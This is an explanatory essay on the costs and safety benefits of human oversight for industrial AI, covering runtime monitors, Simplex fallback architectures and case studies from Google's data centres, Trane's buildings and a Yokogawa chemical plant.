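# Human oversight of industrial AI: what monitoring, explanation and human review cost, and what safety they buy

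## What is added when people oversee an industrial AI system?

Operational technology (OT) is the computers, controllers and networks that run physical equipment, such as waterworks pumps, furnace burners or data-centre chillers. An error in OT can open a valve, for example, and so injure people, wreck machinery or interrupt a town's water supply. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, attributes many of OT's distinctive features to this direct effect on the physical world and treats safety as an overarching priority.

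Companies now use AI in industry to predict faults, inspect products and adjust equipment. To reduce risk, they add software that monitors the AI, tools that explain its outputs, and people who check or override it. These additions, called oversight layers, also cost money, take up staff time and give the plant more parts that can fail.

### From the sensor to the control room

Engineers often describe OT as a stack of levels, called the Purdue model. At the bottom, sensors measure conditions such as temperature and vibration, and actuators move valves and motors. Controllers, one level up, are small rugged computers that read the sensors and drive the actuators by programmed rules. Above them, supervisory software collects readings from a whole line or process and shows them on screens, where operators change settings and respond to alarms. The next level serves the whole site and holds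 production software and the historian, a database of past readings. The company's business networks are at the top.

AI has uses at all these levels. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies map them in their guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies locally. Supervisory systems can use models to detect early signs of equipment trouble, and models run on historian data can predict when a machine will need maintenance. Large language models are mostly used in the business networks, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

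For oversight, how an AI's output is used matters more than the level the AI sits on. Much industrial AI gives advice. For example, a predictive-maintenance model uses a generator's vibration and temperature history to recommend a repair, which people then schedule or ignore. Inspection models use images to pass or reject products. In direct control, the model itself changes a setting, such as a fan's speed. Bad advice does damage only if a person accepts it. A bad inspection decision scraps a sound part or ships a faulty one. A bad control action affects the equipment immediately, and CISA and its partners urge caution with such "active" systems because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them".

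### What counts as human oversight

Human oversight means people monitoring an AI system in operation, with the information and power to intervene, in order to reduce risk. Researchers from computing, psychology, philosophy and law tried to agree on a definition at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025. The seminar report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, defines it similarly, as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system runs, to mitigate risks sufficiently.

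Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has to assign it to particular people and train them for it. They consider it effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so having someone watch a screen is not enough. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), similarly distinguishes involvement that is a "symbolic gesture" from involvement that improves decisions and prevents harm.

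Langer and colleagues give four conditions for a person to oversee an AI system effectively: access to the relevant knowledge, causal power over the system, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The first two account for most of the engineering, and Gaube and colleagues break them down into smaller steps. Suppose an AI controller lets the pressure in a vessel creep upwards. The operator can stop the rise only if a trustworthy pressure reading reaches the control room in time, and the operator notices it among everything else on the screen and understands that it is abnormal. The operator also needs permission to override the AI, the skill to run the vessel without it, and an intervention that still works at that moment and does not cause worse trouble. Oversight fails if any of these steps is missing, so somebody has to build, staff or train for every one.

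An overseer's intentions can undermine the other conditions for oversight. The EDPS cites Robodebt, the Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and could in theory override them, but their performance targets rewarded the number issued. Although the case is not industrial, an operator whose bonus depends on tonnes per shift is in a comparable position when deciding whether to stop the line.

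Writers disagree about where oversight ends and control begins. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" only for operational measures that act before or during an event to prevent a failure. An interlock that keeps a valve from opening past a fixed point would count. They use "oversight" for detecting and correcting failures, reviewing them afterwards and governing the system, and they argue that it prevents harm only when it can trigger a control. Gaube and colleagues include the power to intervene in their definition of oversight. Their wider definition is safer for counting costs, because a company that buys a dashboard to prevent accidents must also pay for a way to stop the machine. Manheim and Homewood's narrower definition is a useful warning against counting the dashboard as prevention.

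### Where the person stands

A person can approve each action before it happens, supervise a running system with the power to stop it, or review what it did afterwards. The literature calls these positions human in the loop, on the loop and after the loop. (The EU AI Act uses "human oversight" more narrowly, for measures during use that let a person intervene.)

Human approval suits slow decisions. A maintenance recommendation can wait a day for an engineer, and CISA and its partners suggest sending such recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process. Someone must then spend time on every decision, including the great majority that need no correction. The danger is that approval becomes a formality. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person is present to tick a box, and nothing in the design supports or respects that person's judgement.

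Having a person supervise an AI with a stop button, instead of approving each action, lets the AI work at its own speed but requires the person to keep watching. This works only if the supervisor can notice a problem and act in time to prevent harm. Manheim and Homewood cite a car's fuel injection as a process too fast for anyone to supervise this way. For such processes, engineers set limits in advance and build the machine to enforce them. Many plants use both methods, for example by keeping an industrial robot inside a safety cage while a person watches the line.

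Review afterwards is the least disruptive kind of oversight, and how much it protects depends on whether anyone can undo the error. Banks can reverse some fraudulent payments, and a factory can recover sound parts from its reject bin, but nobody can undo a vessel rupture, and review can then only help to prevent the next one. This is why the EDPS regards real-time oversight, in which a person can still act before the output takes effect, as potentially the most consequential kind.

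The boundaries between the positions depend partly on how a company diagrams its systems. Manheim and Homewood consider an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. The inspector oversees the line after the event if the two are drawn as separate systems, but is a human in the loop, controlling what leaves the factory, if they are drawn as one. The work is the same either way, but the inspector's wages may look like a cost of oversight in the first case and an ordinary cost of production in the second. Published figures for the cost of oversight are therefore hard to compare unless it is clear which drawing each one is based on.

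Oversight also happens on more than one timescale. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Real-time oversight covers single outputs. In systemic oversight, developers watch aggregate behaviour over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In a small plant, one person is likely to hold several of these roles, and the same engineer may use the model's advice and audit it on the same day.

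### What one modest system acquires

The December 2025 guidance gives a concrete idea of how much human oversight adds to an industrial AI system. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote it: the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary, and its contributors included BP and several companies that sell network or security products. Those vendors may benefit from the safeguards it recommends.

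The agencies organise their advice under four principles: understand AI, consider whether and how to use it in operational technology (OT), set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafe practices. The second principle starts with the question of whether an established technology would do the job, which comes before any oversight. The US National Security Agency, which co-wrote the advice, said in its summary that AI should be integrated only where clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

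CISA and its partners wrote a fictional business case in which a company wants AI to warn of failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The company hopes to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent, and to improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10 per cent. False alarms must be rare, and data collection must not push network use above 80 per cent of bandwidth. The only risk listed is that the company might replace equipment too early. The case omits missed failures, which could cost far more, and the cost of monitoring the model, which the company would have to subtract from the 15 per cent maintenance saving to know what it had gained.

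Later in the same guidance, the agencies set out how engineers should monitor a predictive-maintenance system. The system in their example can only read plant data and make recommendations, so it cannot move anything, but the agencies still add the layers of oversight in the table below. The first two columns come from the guidance, and the third gives the continuing work that each layer would ordinarily create.

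| Layer | What it does | Continuing work |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detection | Flags unusual values among the model's downtime predictions | Setting the limits, looking into each flag |
| Dashboards | Show the model's performance in real time, ideally on existing control-room screens | Watching them, keeping them accurate |
| Audit trail | Records times, inputs and outputs | Storing the records, reading them after an incident |
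| Security testing | Probes the AI's functions for weaknesses at regular intervals | Hiring testers, repairing what they find |
| Network controls | Restrict the traffic into and out of the system | Updating the rules when connections change |
| Performance indicators and review meetings | Bring operators, vendors and governance boards together over the results | Preparing, attending, following up |

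Outlier detection shows how little a single layer may cover. The agencies propose statistical process control, a method from factory quality work. An engineer calculates the average and standard deviation of the model's predictions during a period of normal operation, then sets limits above and below the average, commonly at three standard deviations. The software flags any prediction outside the limits. If the values follow a bell curve, about one in 370 will fall outside even when nothing is wrong, so a plant with hundreds of machines will routinely get false alerts, and operators already struggle with too many alarms. The method also catches only unusual predictions, so it misses wrong ones that look normal. If a model predicts another healthy month while a bearing wears out, its prediction will stay well inside the limits.

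The table's list is also incomplete. Elsewhere in the guidance, CISA and its partners ask owners to keep an inventory of AI components, train staff to check the AI against other sensors, write operating procedures, test on separate equipment before going live, and provide a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. They don't estimate what any of these measures would cost. A large utility may already have most of them and only need to extend them, while a small manufacturer could have none.

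The agencies write that adding AI "usually requires increasing the complexity of the overall system", and they link this to safety risks and harder troubleshooting. They also say that integrating AI into an existing OT network "inevitably generates new failure states", which operators must then work into their safety and incident procedures. The agencies do not say the same of the oversight layers they recommend, but it probably applies to them too, since they are mostly software connected to the same network. Gaube and colleagues do extend the point to oversight. Their template for documenting oversight has an entry for the failure modes of the oversight technology, such as delayed data, and they warn that attackers may target the oversight arrangements.

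The agencies give mixed advice on explanation tools. In their chapter on training, they advise operators to request clear documentation of how an AI reached its output. But in the chapter on oversight, they say such tools are meant for developers and call it "an open question" whether the techniques would be adequate for OT. A company following the guidance could therefore pay for an explanation layer that the agencies have not said will work in a plant.

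The agencies have extended their caution to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Their joint guidance from May 2026, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), again lists increased complexity among the security considerations. When announcing it, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advised organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks, with continuous monitoring and human oversight. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, quotes the advice that people approve any action "where the cost of error is high", such as a system reset.

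### The cost in complexity

An oversight layer makes an industrial AI system more complex by adding components, interactions, operating states and roles for people to fill. The added components create interactions because each may exchange data with others or depend on them. Operating states are combinations of working and failed parts, which engineers must think about and, where it matters, test.

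The number of possible interactions and states grows faster than the number of components. Suppose a predictive-maintenance system consists of a sensor feed, a historian and a model. These three components can form 3 pairs. Adding an outlier detector, a dashboard, an audit log and a network gateway makes seven components and 21 possible pairs. If each component either works or does not, the number of combinations rises from 8 to 128. NIST also recommends that a plant be able to step down from normal operation to emergency operation with less automation, and from there to fully manual running. With three modes, the 128 combinations become 384. These are upper limits, since many pairs never interact and engineers can dismiss whole groups of states together. But someone has to establish which groups are safe to dismiss, and the count leaves out components that seem to work but are wrong, such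 as a dashboard frozen on yesterday's healthy reading.

Gaube and colleagues tried their template on an AI hiring system and found that naming two official overseers created a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. They also tried it on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not in a factory. A factory would have the same problem if its night shift assumed the vendor was watching the model.

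Complexity adds three kinds of cost. Building cost covers design, purchase, integration and testing before the system goes live. Running cost covers the staff who watch and review, software upkeep, the investigation of alerts, and the training that keeps manual skills alive. The third kind, forgone performance, is the benefit the AI would have delivered if nobody had slowed, restricted or stopped it. Suppose a company spends £2 million a year on cooling, and an AI controller could save 10 per cent of that if left alone but only 7 per cent within cautious limits. The limits cost the company £60,000 a year in lost savings, which do not appear on any invoice. The real loss may be smaller if the extra saving would have come from running the equipment closer to failure.

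To work out what oversight costs, a company should compare the same AI with and without its oversight layers. Comparing it with a plant that has no AI would count the model's complexity as a cost of oversight. The company should also leave out equipment the plant would need anyway, such as network controls on a site that already exports data. Manheim and Homewood accept that supervision sometimes costs more than the risk it removes. They add that developers find it easy to call an application harmless without examining what it could do, and they want anyone who leaves supervision out to state the reasons, with the costs and benefits.

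## What has to be built around an AI that controls equipment?

CISA and its partners put six layers of oversight around a generator model that could only give advice. An AI that opens valves or sets fan speeds itself needs more, because a bad action can do harm before anyone sees it. Engineers usually keep a simpler controller ready to take over from the AI, and add software that decides when to switch.

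### The Simplex design

Lui Sha set out the standard version of this arrangement, which engineers call the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha's argument starts from the effort needed to make software reliable. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's lecture slides on Sha's paper, gives the model behind it. The chance that a program runs for a time t without failing is e^(−kCt/E), where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on developing it and k is a constant. More complex programs have more bugs, and the effort available to remove them is limited by the budget.

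Suppose a control program has complexity 1, the company has 10 units of effort to spend on it, and kt equals 1. The program then has a 90 per cent chance of running through the period without failing. If three teams instead split the effort to write independent versions that vote on each output, each version has only a 74 per cent chance, and the chance that at least two run without failing is 83 per cent, so the system is less reliable. But spending 2 units on a program a tenth as complex gives that program a 95 per cent chance and leaves 8 units for the complex one. If the simple program can do the essential job and can always take over in time, the plant has at least a 95 per cent chance of staying safe, however bad the complex program is. Most of the engineering in this arrangement, called a Simplex system, goes into making sure that the simple program can take over in time.

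The design has four parts. A high-performance controller, here the AI, runs the equipment most of the time, although nobody has proved it safe. A fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. A runtime monitor watches the plant and the AI's proposed actions, and switching logic connects one controller or the other to the equipment. In each control cycle, they work like this:

1. The AI proposes an action, such as opening a valve further.
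2. The monitor reads the plant's sensors and works out where the action could take the plant before the next check.
3. If the fallback controller could still rescue the plant from there, the switching logic lets the action through.
4. If not, the switching logic discards the action and puts the fallback controller in charge.
5. Once the plant is safe and stable again, the switching logic can return control to the AI.

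*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) lists the last step, switching back, as one of the two functions of the decision module, its term for the monitor and switching logic together.

The monitor has to check only that the AI's action is safe, not that it is a good one. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, compares this to sorting a list. A company can safely use a fast, unverified sorting program if a small checker confirms that the output is in order and a slow, verified program takes over whenever the fast one fails the check or runs out of time. A control command usually has no correct answer to check against, but it is enough to check that the plant will still be within its stability margin after the command. The system therefore rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the others without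 proof that they are good.

The fallback controller is often something the company already has. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777's normal flight software was new and complex, but the secondary controller used control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The fallback can also be very crude. In Auto GCAS, which steers aircraft away from the ground, it is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

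### The recoverable region

Every plant has states that its owners consider acceptable, such as a tank that is not overflowing. The recoverable region is the smaller set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the plant acceptable from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) notes that this region has to allow for the inertia of the physical system. Foo compares this to a driver who brakes just before a wall and hits it, even though the car was in an acceptable position until then.

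A water tank shows how to calculate where the switch must happen. Suppose the tank is 5 metres high, with a floor area of 10 square metres, and an AI controls the inlet valve to keep it as full as possible. At full flow, water enters at 100 litres a second, so the level rises by 1 centimetre a second. The fallback controller closes the valve, which takes 20 seconds. To be cautious, assume that water keeps entering at this rate until the valve is shut.

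The level can rise another 20 centimetres while the valve closes, so the recoverable region ends at 4.80 metres. But the fallback can't wait until the gauge reads 4.80. If the monitor checks the level every 5 seconds, the water may rise 5 centimetres between checks, and if the gauge can be wrong by 3 centimetres, the true level may be that much higher than the reading. The switching level is therefore:

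5.00 − 0.01 × (20 + 5) − 0.03 = 4.72 metres

If the limit were 4.80 metres instead, a reading just under it could mean a true level of 4.83. Five seconds later the water would be at 4.88, the monitor would switch to the fallback, and the level would reach 5.08 before the valve had closed. About 800 litres would overflow even though every component had worked as designed.

Because of the safety margin, the AI can never use the top 28 centimetres of the tank, nearly 6 per cent of its capacity. Checking every second would recover 4 centimetres, and a valve that closed in 10 seconds would recover 10 centimetres. The company could also fit a flow meter, so that the monitor could allow a higher level when the tank is filling slowly. At half speed, for example, the fallback can still act in time at 4.90 metres. But the monitor would then depend on a second sensor and on more complicated logic, which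 somebody would have to verify.

The region can also shrink without anyone changing the software. If the valve gets sticky and takes 40 seconds to close, a switching level of 4.72 will no longer prevent an overflow. Somebody has to keep timing the valve as part of maintaining the monitor.

The region is harder to find for a real plant than for the tank because many quantities change together. For some systems, engineers can calculate it. Foo describes a method that finds the largest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere with as many dimensions as the plant has variables) that fits within the plant's limits, such that the fallback controller will keep the plant inside it if it starts there. But chemical plants typically have no precise mathematical model, so engineers may have to find the region by experiment. That is slow, and they can't safely explore the dangerous part of the region very thoroughly.

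Researchers are still working out how to derive a safe switching rule. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that this depends on how well engineers can characterise the recoverable region. A cautious estimate keeps the plant safe but hands control to the fallback more often than necessary, so the company loses some of the benefit it bought the AI for. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies the architecture to deep-learning controllers, notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use case. A company with ten different processes should expect to pay for this work ten times, although the later rules may take less time.

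### What engineers have to build and test

Even the tank needs a surprising amount of work beyond the AI itself.

| Part | What engineers have to establish | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Which states of the plant are unacceptable | Overflow at 5 metres |
| Fallback controller | That it keeps the plant safe from every recoverable state | Closing the inlet stops the rise, and the water has somewhere else to go |
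| Sensors | How wrong or late the readings can be | The gauge is within 3 centimetres |
| Actuators | How slowly they respond at worst | The valve shuts within 20 seconds |
| Switching rule | That it acts early enough, but not needlessly early | Switch at 4.72 metres |
| Return rule | That the two controllers do not keep swapping | Return to the AI only below, say, 4.40 metres |
| Isolation | That a fault in the AI cannot disable the monitor or the fallback | A separate processor |
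| Manual control | That operators can see which controller is in charge and can replace it | A switch and an indicator in the control room |

The fallback controller and the switching module need to be isolated from the AI. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety guarantee holds only if both run correctly in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the AI, a crash can stop all three. *S3A* (2012) describes a design that puts the fallback and the switching logic on a dedicated chip, away from the processor that runs the complex controller. It argues that this also helps against attackers, and gives the example of Stuxnet, malware that reprogrammed industrial controllers. Canadian regulation goes further and requires a nuclear plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems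 to Reduce Complexity*. Separation means more hardware to buy and maintain, and a single failure can still affect several layers, such as a faulty level gauge that gives both the AI and the monitor a wrong reading.

Engineers disagree about how much of this they need to prove. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes one school that requires extensive verification of the fallback, the monitor and the switching logic, to get a complex controller certified when engineers cannot verify the controller itself to current standards. Another school does not assume that the fallback is safe or verified. In the industrial deployments described below, the fallback was mostly the plant's old controller, which people trusted because it had worked for years.

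### Google's data centres

The cooling of Google's data centres is the best-known case of a company moving from human approval to direct AI control. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned from the system, for example, to spread the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

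So the company gave the AI direct control, and announced this in 2018. Every five minutes, the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sends the combination it chooses to the data centre. That makes 288 decisions a day, far more than an operator with other duties could check properly. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms built around this control.

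Two of the safeguards work before an action reaches the equipment. With uncertainty estimation, the AI calculates how confident it is in each possible action and drops those with low confidence. With two-layer verification, the AI system checks the chosen action against the operators' list of safety constraints, and the data centre's local control system then checks it against a separate set. Because the AI runs in the cloud, the local system could still refuse the instruction if something went wrong there or on the way.

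Two more safeguards run continuously. One is monitoring for violations of the safety constraints. The other is communication between the cloud and the data centre, presumably because a plant that lost contact with its AI could keep following an old instruction as the weather changed.

The remaining four mechanisms take control away from the AI. If the AI violates a constraint, the system automatically fails over to a neutral state. The transfer is smooth, because a sudden change in pumps and fans could cause other problems. Conventional rules and heuristics serve as the backup. A human can override anything the AI does at any time.

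This is close to the Simplex design, but the failover Gamble and Gao describe happens when the AI violates a constraint, whereas a Simplex monitor switches to the fallback while it can still prevent the violation. Google's arrangement protects the equipment only if the constraints are set well short of the point where damage occurs, as the 4.72-metre line is in the tank.

When direct control began, the cooling system used about 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than it had historically. Nine months later it used around 30 per cent less. Gamble and Gao attribute the larger saving to the growth in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Because the comparison is with the data centres' own past, other changes over the same period could account for some of the saving. The figures also cover only cooling, which is one part of a data centre's electricity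 use.

Google could probably have saved more energy if it had not deliberately confined the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed. Gamble and Gao call this a trade-off between risk and reward. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. They do not estimate how much more energy a wider range would have saved, although this would be one of the most useful numbers for anyone deciding how tightly to limit an AI.

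### Two buildings with more constraints

DeepMind and Google then tried a similar system in two commercial buildings with Trane Technologies, which provides building management systems. One site was a university campus, and the other housed shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the work in far more detail than Google gave for its data centres. In reinforcement learning, an AI learns from the results of its own actions, in this case how much energy the cooling plant used.

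For three months at each site, the AI and Trane's existing rule-based controller alternated daily. The researchers compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and demand for cooling, and excluded the first two hours after each handover. The AI used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and kept within the comfort limits about as often as the old controller. This test was fairer than Google's comparison with the past, and probably tougher because Trane had tuned the old controller while preparing the buildings. But the trials were short and did not cover the year's most extreme weather, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rightly describes them as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

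Writing down the limits took a lot of work. The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to express every limit mathematically. Some of the constraints conflicted, so in certain control cycles the AI had no permitted action. Others were too strict. When the researchers compared the two controllers' decisions, they found that the old one was taking useful actions that the AI was forbidden to take. They worked with Trane to relax those limits, which had been reducing the company's savings without protecting anything.

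The action constraints were simple to enforce, because the software could discard any action outside them. To enforce the constraints on sensor readings, the system had to predict the readings. It used ten neural networks with the same structure and treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. It allowed an action only if the average prediction plus one standard deviation stayed within the limit. Suppose the chilled water must not go above 45°F and the average prediction is 44°F. The system allows the action if the standard deviation is half a degree, but discards it if the standard deviation is a degree and a half. The researchers still could not guarantee that the readings would stay within limits. They also let the AI choose less certain but promising actions 5 per cent of the time so that it would keep learning, which at one decision every five minutes is about 14 experiments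 a day on a working building.

The model also needed its own tests. At first, it predicted energy use quite well while ignoring the actions it was supposed to choose between. The old controller had nearly always done the same thing in the same conditions, so the model could score well from the conditions alone, and an ordinary accuracy dashboard would have missed the fault. To catch it, the researchers worked with cooling experts to write down a few dozen relationships that ought to hold, such as how energy use should change if one chiller ran instead of two. They tested the model against these relationships and combined the results into a single score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

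Some sensors were stuck, some gave physically impossible readings, and some used different units from the constraints. The researchers made a checklist of the problems they found at the first site, which made the work at the second much quicker. They also used hand-written rules, instead of the learned model, to choose how many chillers to run. Chillers should not switch on and off more than once every two hours, and the model could not predict nearly that far ahead.

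The buildings used the old controller as a fallback, and it stayed in charge by default until an operator flipped a switch to give the AI control. The system went back to the old controller automatically if the AI broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce an action. Google or Trane could also take control away from the AI manually, and somebody at Trane then had to flip the switch again before the AI could return. This is a sensible return rule for a building, because a few extra hours on the old controller only waste some electricity.

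Luo and colleagues give no figures for hours or money, though they repeatedly mention how much time the work took, and the paper has 36 authors. They could not test the value of each safeguard separately because the trials were too short and the weather too variable. The experiment therefore shows that the whole package worked, but not which parts a company on a smaller budget could leave out. That matters because the savings at one building are modest. If a building spent £500,000 a year on energy for its cooling plant, a saving of 9 to 13 per cent would be worth £45,000 to £65,000 a year, roughly the cost of one engineer. Luo and colleagues say that large-scale impact would require much less engineering at each new site.

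### A distillation column in Japan

The longest-running case comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, owned by JSR until 2022 and now by ENEOS Materials. One of its columns purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. Earlier attempts to automate the job with model-based control and rule-based automation had both failed, according to *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026). Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, proposed trying reinforcement learning.

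The preparations took much longer than the test. Yokogawa (2022) dates the project from August 2020 to February 2022. Engineers built a simulator of the plant and trained the AI in it. They checked the AI's behaviour against past data, including what it did when problems occurred, and then against live data. They also asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators then spent six months reviewing the AI's recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted. After that, the AI controlled the valves itself for 35 days in January and February 2022. The article, which Yokogawa sponsored, says that the AI made no off-specification product and that no operator had to take over.

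Human approval added less work in Yokkaichi than at Google. Operators in Yokkaichi were already adjusting the valves nearly 100 times a day, so entering the AI's values instead of their own added little work beyond deciding whether to accept them. At Google, recommendations created new manual work in data centres that already ran largely on automatic rules. The work added by human approval can therefore range from almost none to more than a plant can sustain, depending on what people were doing before.

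The AI ran inside rule-based limits, and the plant kept its existing alarms and interlocks. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Control Global that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Operators could stop the AI at any time and return to conventional control. During the 35 days, several of them rang a colleague to ask whether to stop it. They were nervous because the AI moved the valves in ways they had not thought of, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. An override is less useful if the operator isn't sure when to use it, and the months of joint running presumably helped operators judge that.

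After a maintenance shutdown the test continued for most of a year, through temperature changes of about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the column used 40 per cent less steam than under manual control, and that ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the system. By 2026 it had run for more than four years, and Sakura reports no model-related problems. The 40 per cent is not comparable with the 9 and 13 per cent in Trane's buildings, because the baseline in Yokkaichi was people judging two valves by hand, while Trane's was a well-tuned automatic controller. Savings should be smaller at a plant whose conventional automation already works.

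Yokogawa's accounts leave some doubt about how much upkeep the system has needed. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said that the same AI model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. In a later customer story, it said that a new version started in April 2022, after the shutdown, and that staff were still refining the model. Both accounts can be true, but the customer story implies continuing engineering work that the announcement does not mention.

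The fallback may also become harder to maintain over time. Earlier automation had failed on this column, so stopping the AI means going back to adjusting the valves by hand. Yokogawa says one benefit of the AI is that the plant no longer needs highly experienced operators to do this round the clock. But manual control is a reliable fallback only while the plant still has people who are good at it.

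### Recent deployments and the missing costs

Yokogawa has since applied AI to larger systems. In October 2025 it announced that several coordinated AI agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) describes much the same preparation as in Yokkaichi: a simulator, an evaluation of the agents' reliability, and integration with the existing control system so that its safety functions still applied. The companies extended the AI's control in three phases. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5 per cent less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way. With several agents, engineers also have to check what happens when one stops or malfunctions while the others keep running, but the announcement does not describe any such tests.

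Brewing beer is a much less dangerous example. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan says the company's AI cut a Japanese craft brewer's fermentation time from 336 hours to 240. Yokogawa describes the system as an AI-guided temperature schedule. If the schedule is wrong, the brewer loses a batch, so a company could reasonably build much less around this AI than around one at a gas plant.

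Gopalakrishnan also gives the most useful published figure on effort. A typical deployment takes one to two years, even though the modelling can go faster, because the customer wants the system tested and validated before it controls anything. This roughly matches Yokkaichi, where the work took 18 months, including 35 days of autonomous operation. If most of that time goes on validation, oversight could be the larger part of such a project's cost, but nobody has published a breakdown that would show whether it is.

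Companies readily publish percentage savings, trial lengths and outlines of their safety measures. But the accounts of Google, Trane's buildings, Yokkaichi and Fadhili all omit the price of the system, the engineering hours, the operators' time, the annual cost of upkeep and how often the fallback took over in routine use. Without the plant's steam or electricity bill, a reader can't convert the percentage saved into money.

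The closest available figure to a price is on one of Chai's slides, which gives "$500K to $2M typical implementation costs with unclear returns". The figure is for AI in manufacturing generally, has no clear source and does not separate out the cost of oversight. The Yokkaichi project would be hard to price even from its invoices, because the Japanese government subsidised it and JSR's own staff supplied plant data, connected the AI to the control system and assessed its safety. Part of the cost of oversight was therefore in JSR's payroll and would not appear in a vendor's quotation.

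Some of the missing figures probably exist, since Yokogawa offered consulting that included cost-effectiveness calculations when it launched its commercial AI control service in 2023. A buyer could ask for the calculation from an earlier project and for the number of times the fallback had taken over. A fallback used twice a year would mainly be insurance, but if the AI handed over every night, the company would need to staff the plant almost as if the AI were not there.

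## What does it take to keep the monitors working?

A runtime monitor checks an AI against limits that engineers chose for particular sensors and products and one version of the model. All of these change over a plant's life, so the limits can become wrong even when the monitor's software works correctly.

A monitor might compare the temperature of a pump's bearing with a model's prediction and raise an alert when the bearing is more than 6°C hotter than predicted. If a technician replaces a thermometer that always read 3°C low, the readings rise by 3°C and use up half the margin, though the bearing hasn't changed. If the plant switches to a thicker product, the pump works harder and may run hotter than it ever did in the training data. Retraining the model can do more harm than either. If the recent data include weeks when the bearing was wearing out, the new model learns to predict the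 higher temperature as normal, and the monitor no longer raises an alert when it should.

### Technical debt

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, the classic account of this upkeep, was written by Sculley, Holt and eight other Google engineers in 2015. It argues that machine learning is fairly quick and cheap to develop and deploy, but difficult and expensive to maintain. It borrows the term technical debt, a 1992 metaphor for the long-term costs of moving quickly in software engineering. Three of its examples apply well to industrial plants.

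Entanglement means that a model mixes its inputs, so a change to one can alter how much the model relies on all the others. Sculley and colleagues sum this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They describe an input that was badly calibrated when the model was trained. The model adapted to the error, so its predictions suddenly get worse when somebody corrects the input without telling the model's owners. In a plant, a technician who correctly recalibrates a flow meter may worsen the predictions of a model used in another building.

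Undeclared consumers are people or programs that use a model's output without its owners knowing. Suppose a maintenance model writes a failure score to the historian, and a storekeeper's spreadsheet orders a spare part whenever the score passes 0.6. The engineers then retrain the model, and wear that used to score above 0.6 now scores 0.5. They adjust their own alerts to match, but the spreadsheet stops ordering parts.

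Configuration debt builds up in the settings around a model, which can run to more lines than the code in a mature system. Sculley and colleagues give the example of one input that a system logged wrongly for a few days and another that did not exist before a certain date. Similarly, a plant might have a vibration sensor that was mounted backwards for a week in March. The settings for every model and monitor that uses the March data have to account for that week, and an engineer who forgets it may set limits that are far too wide.

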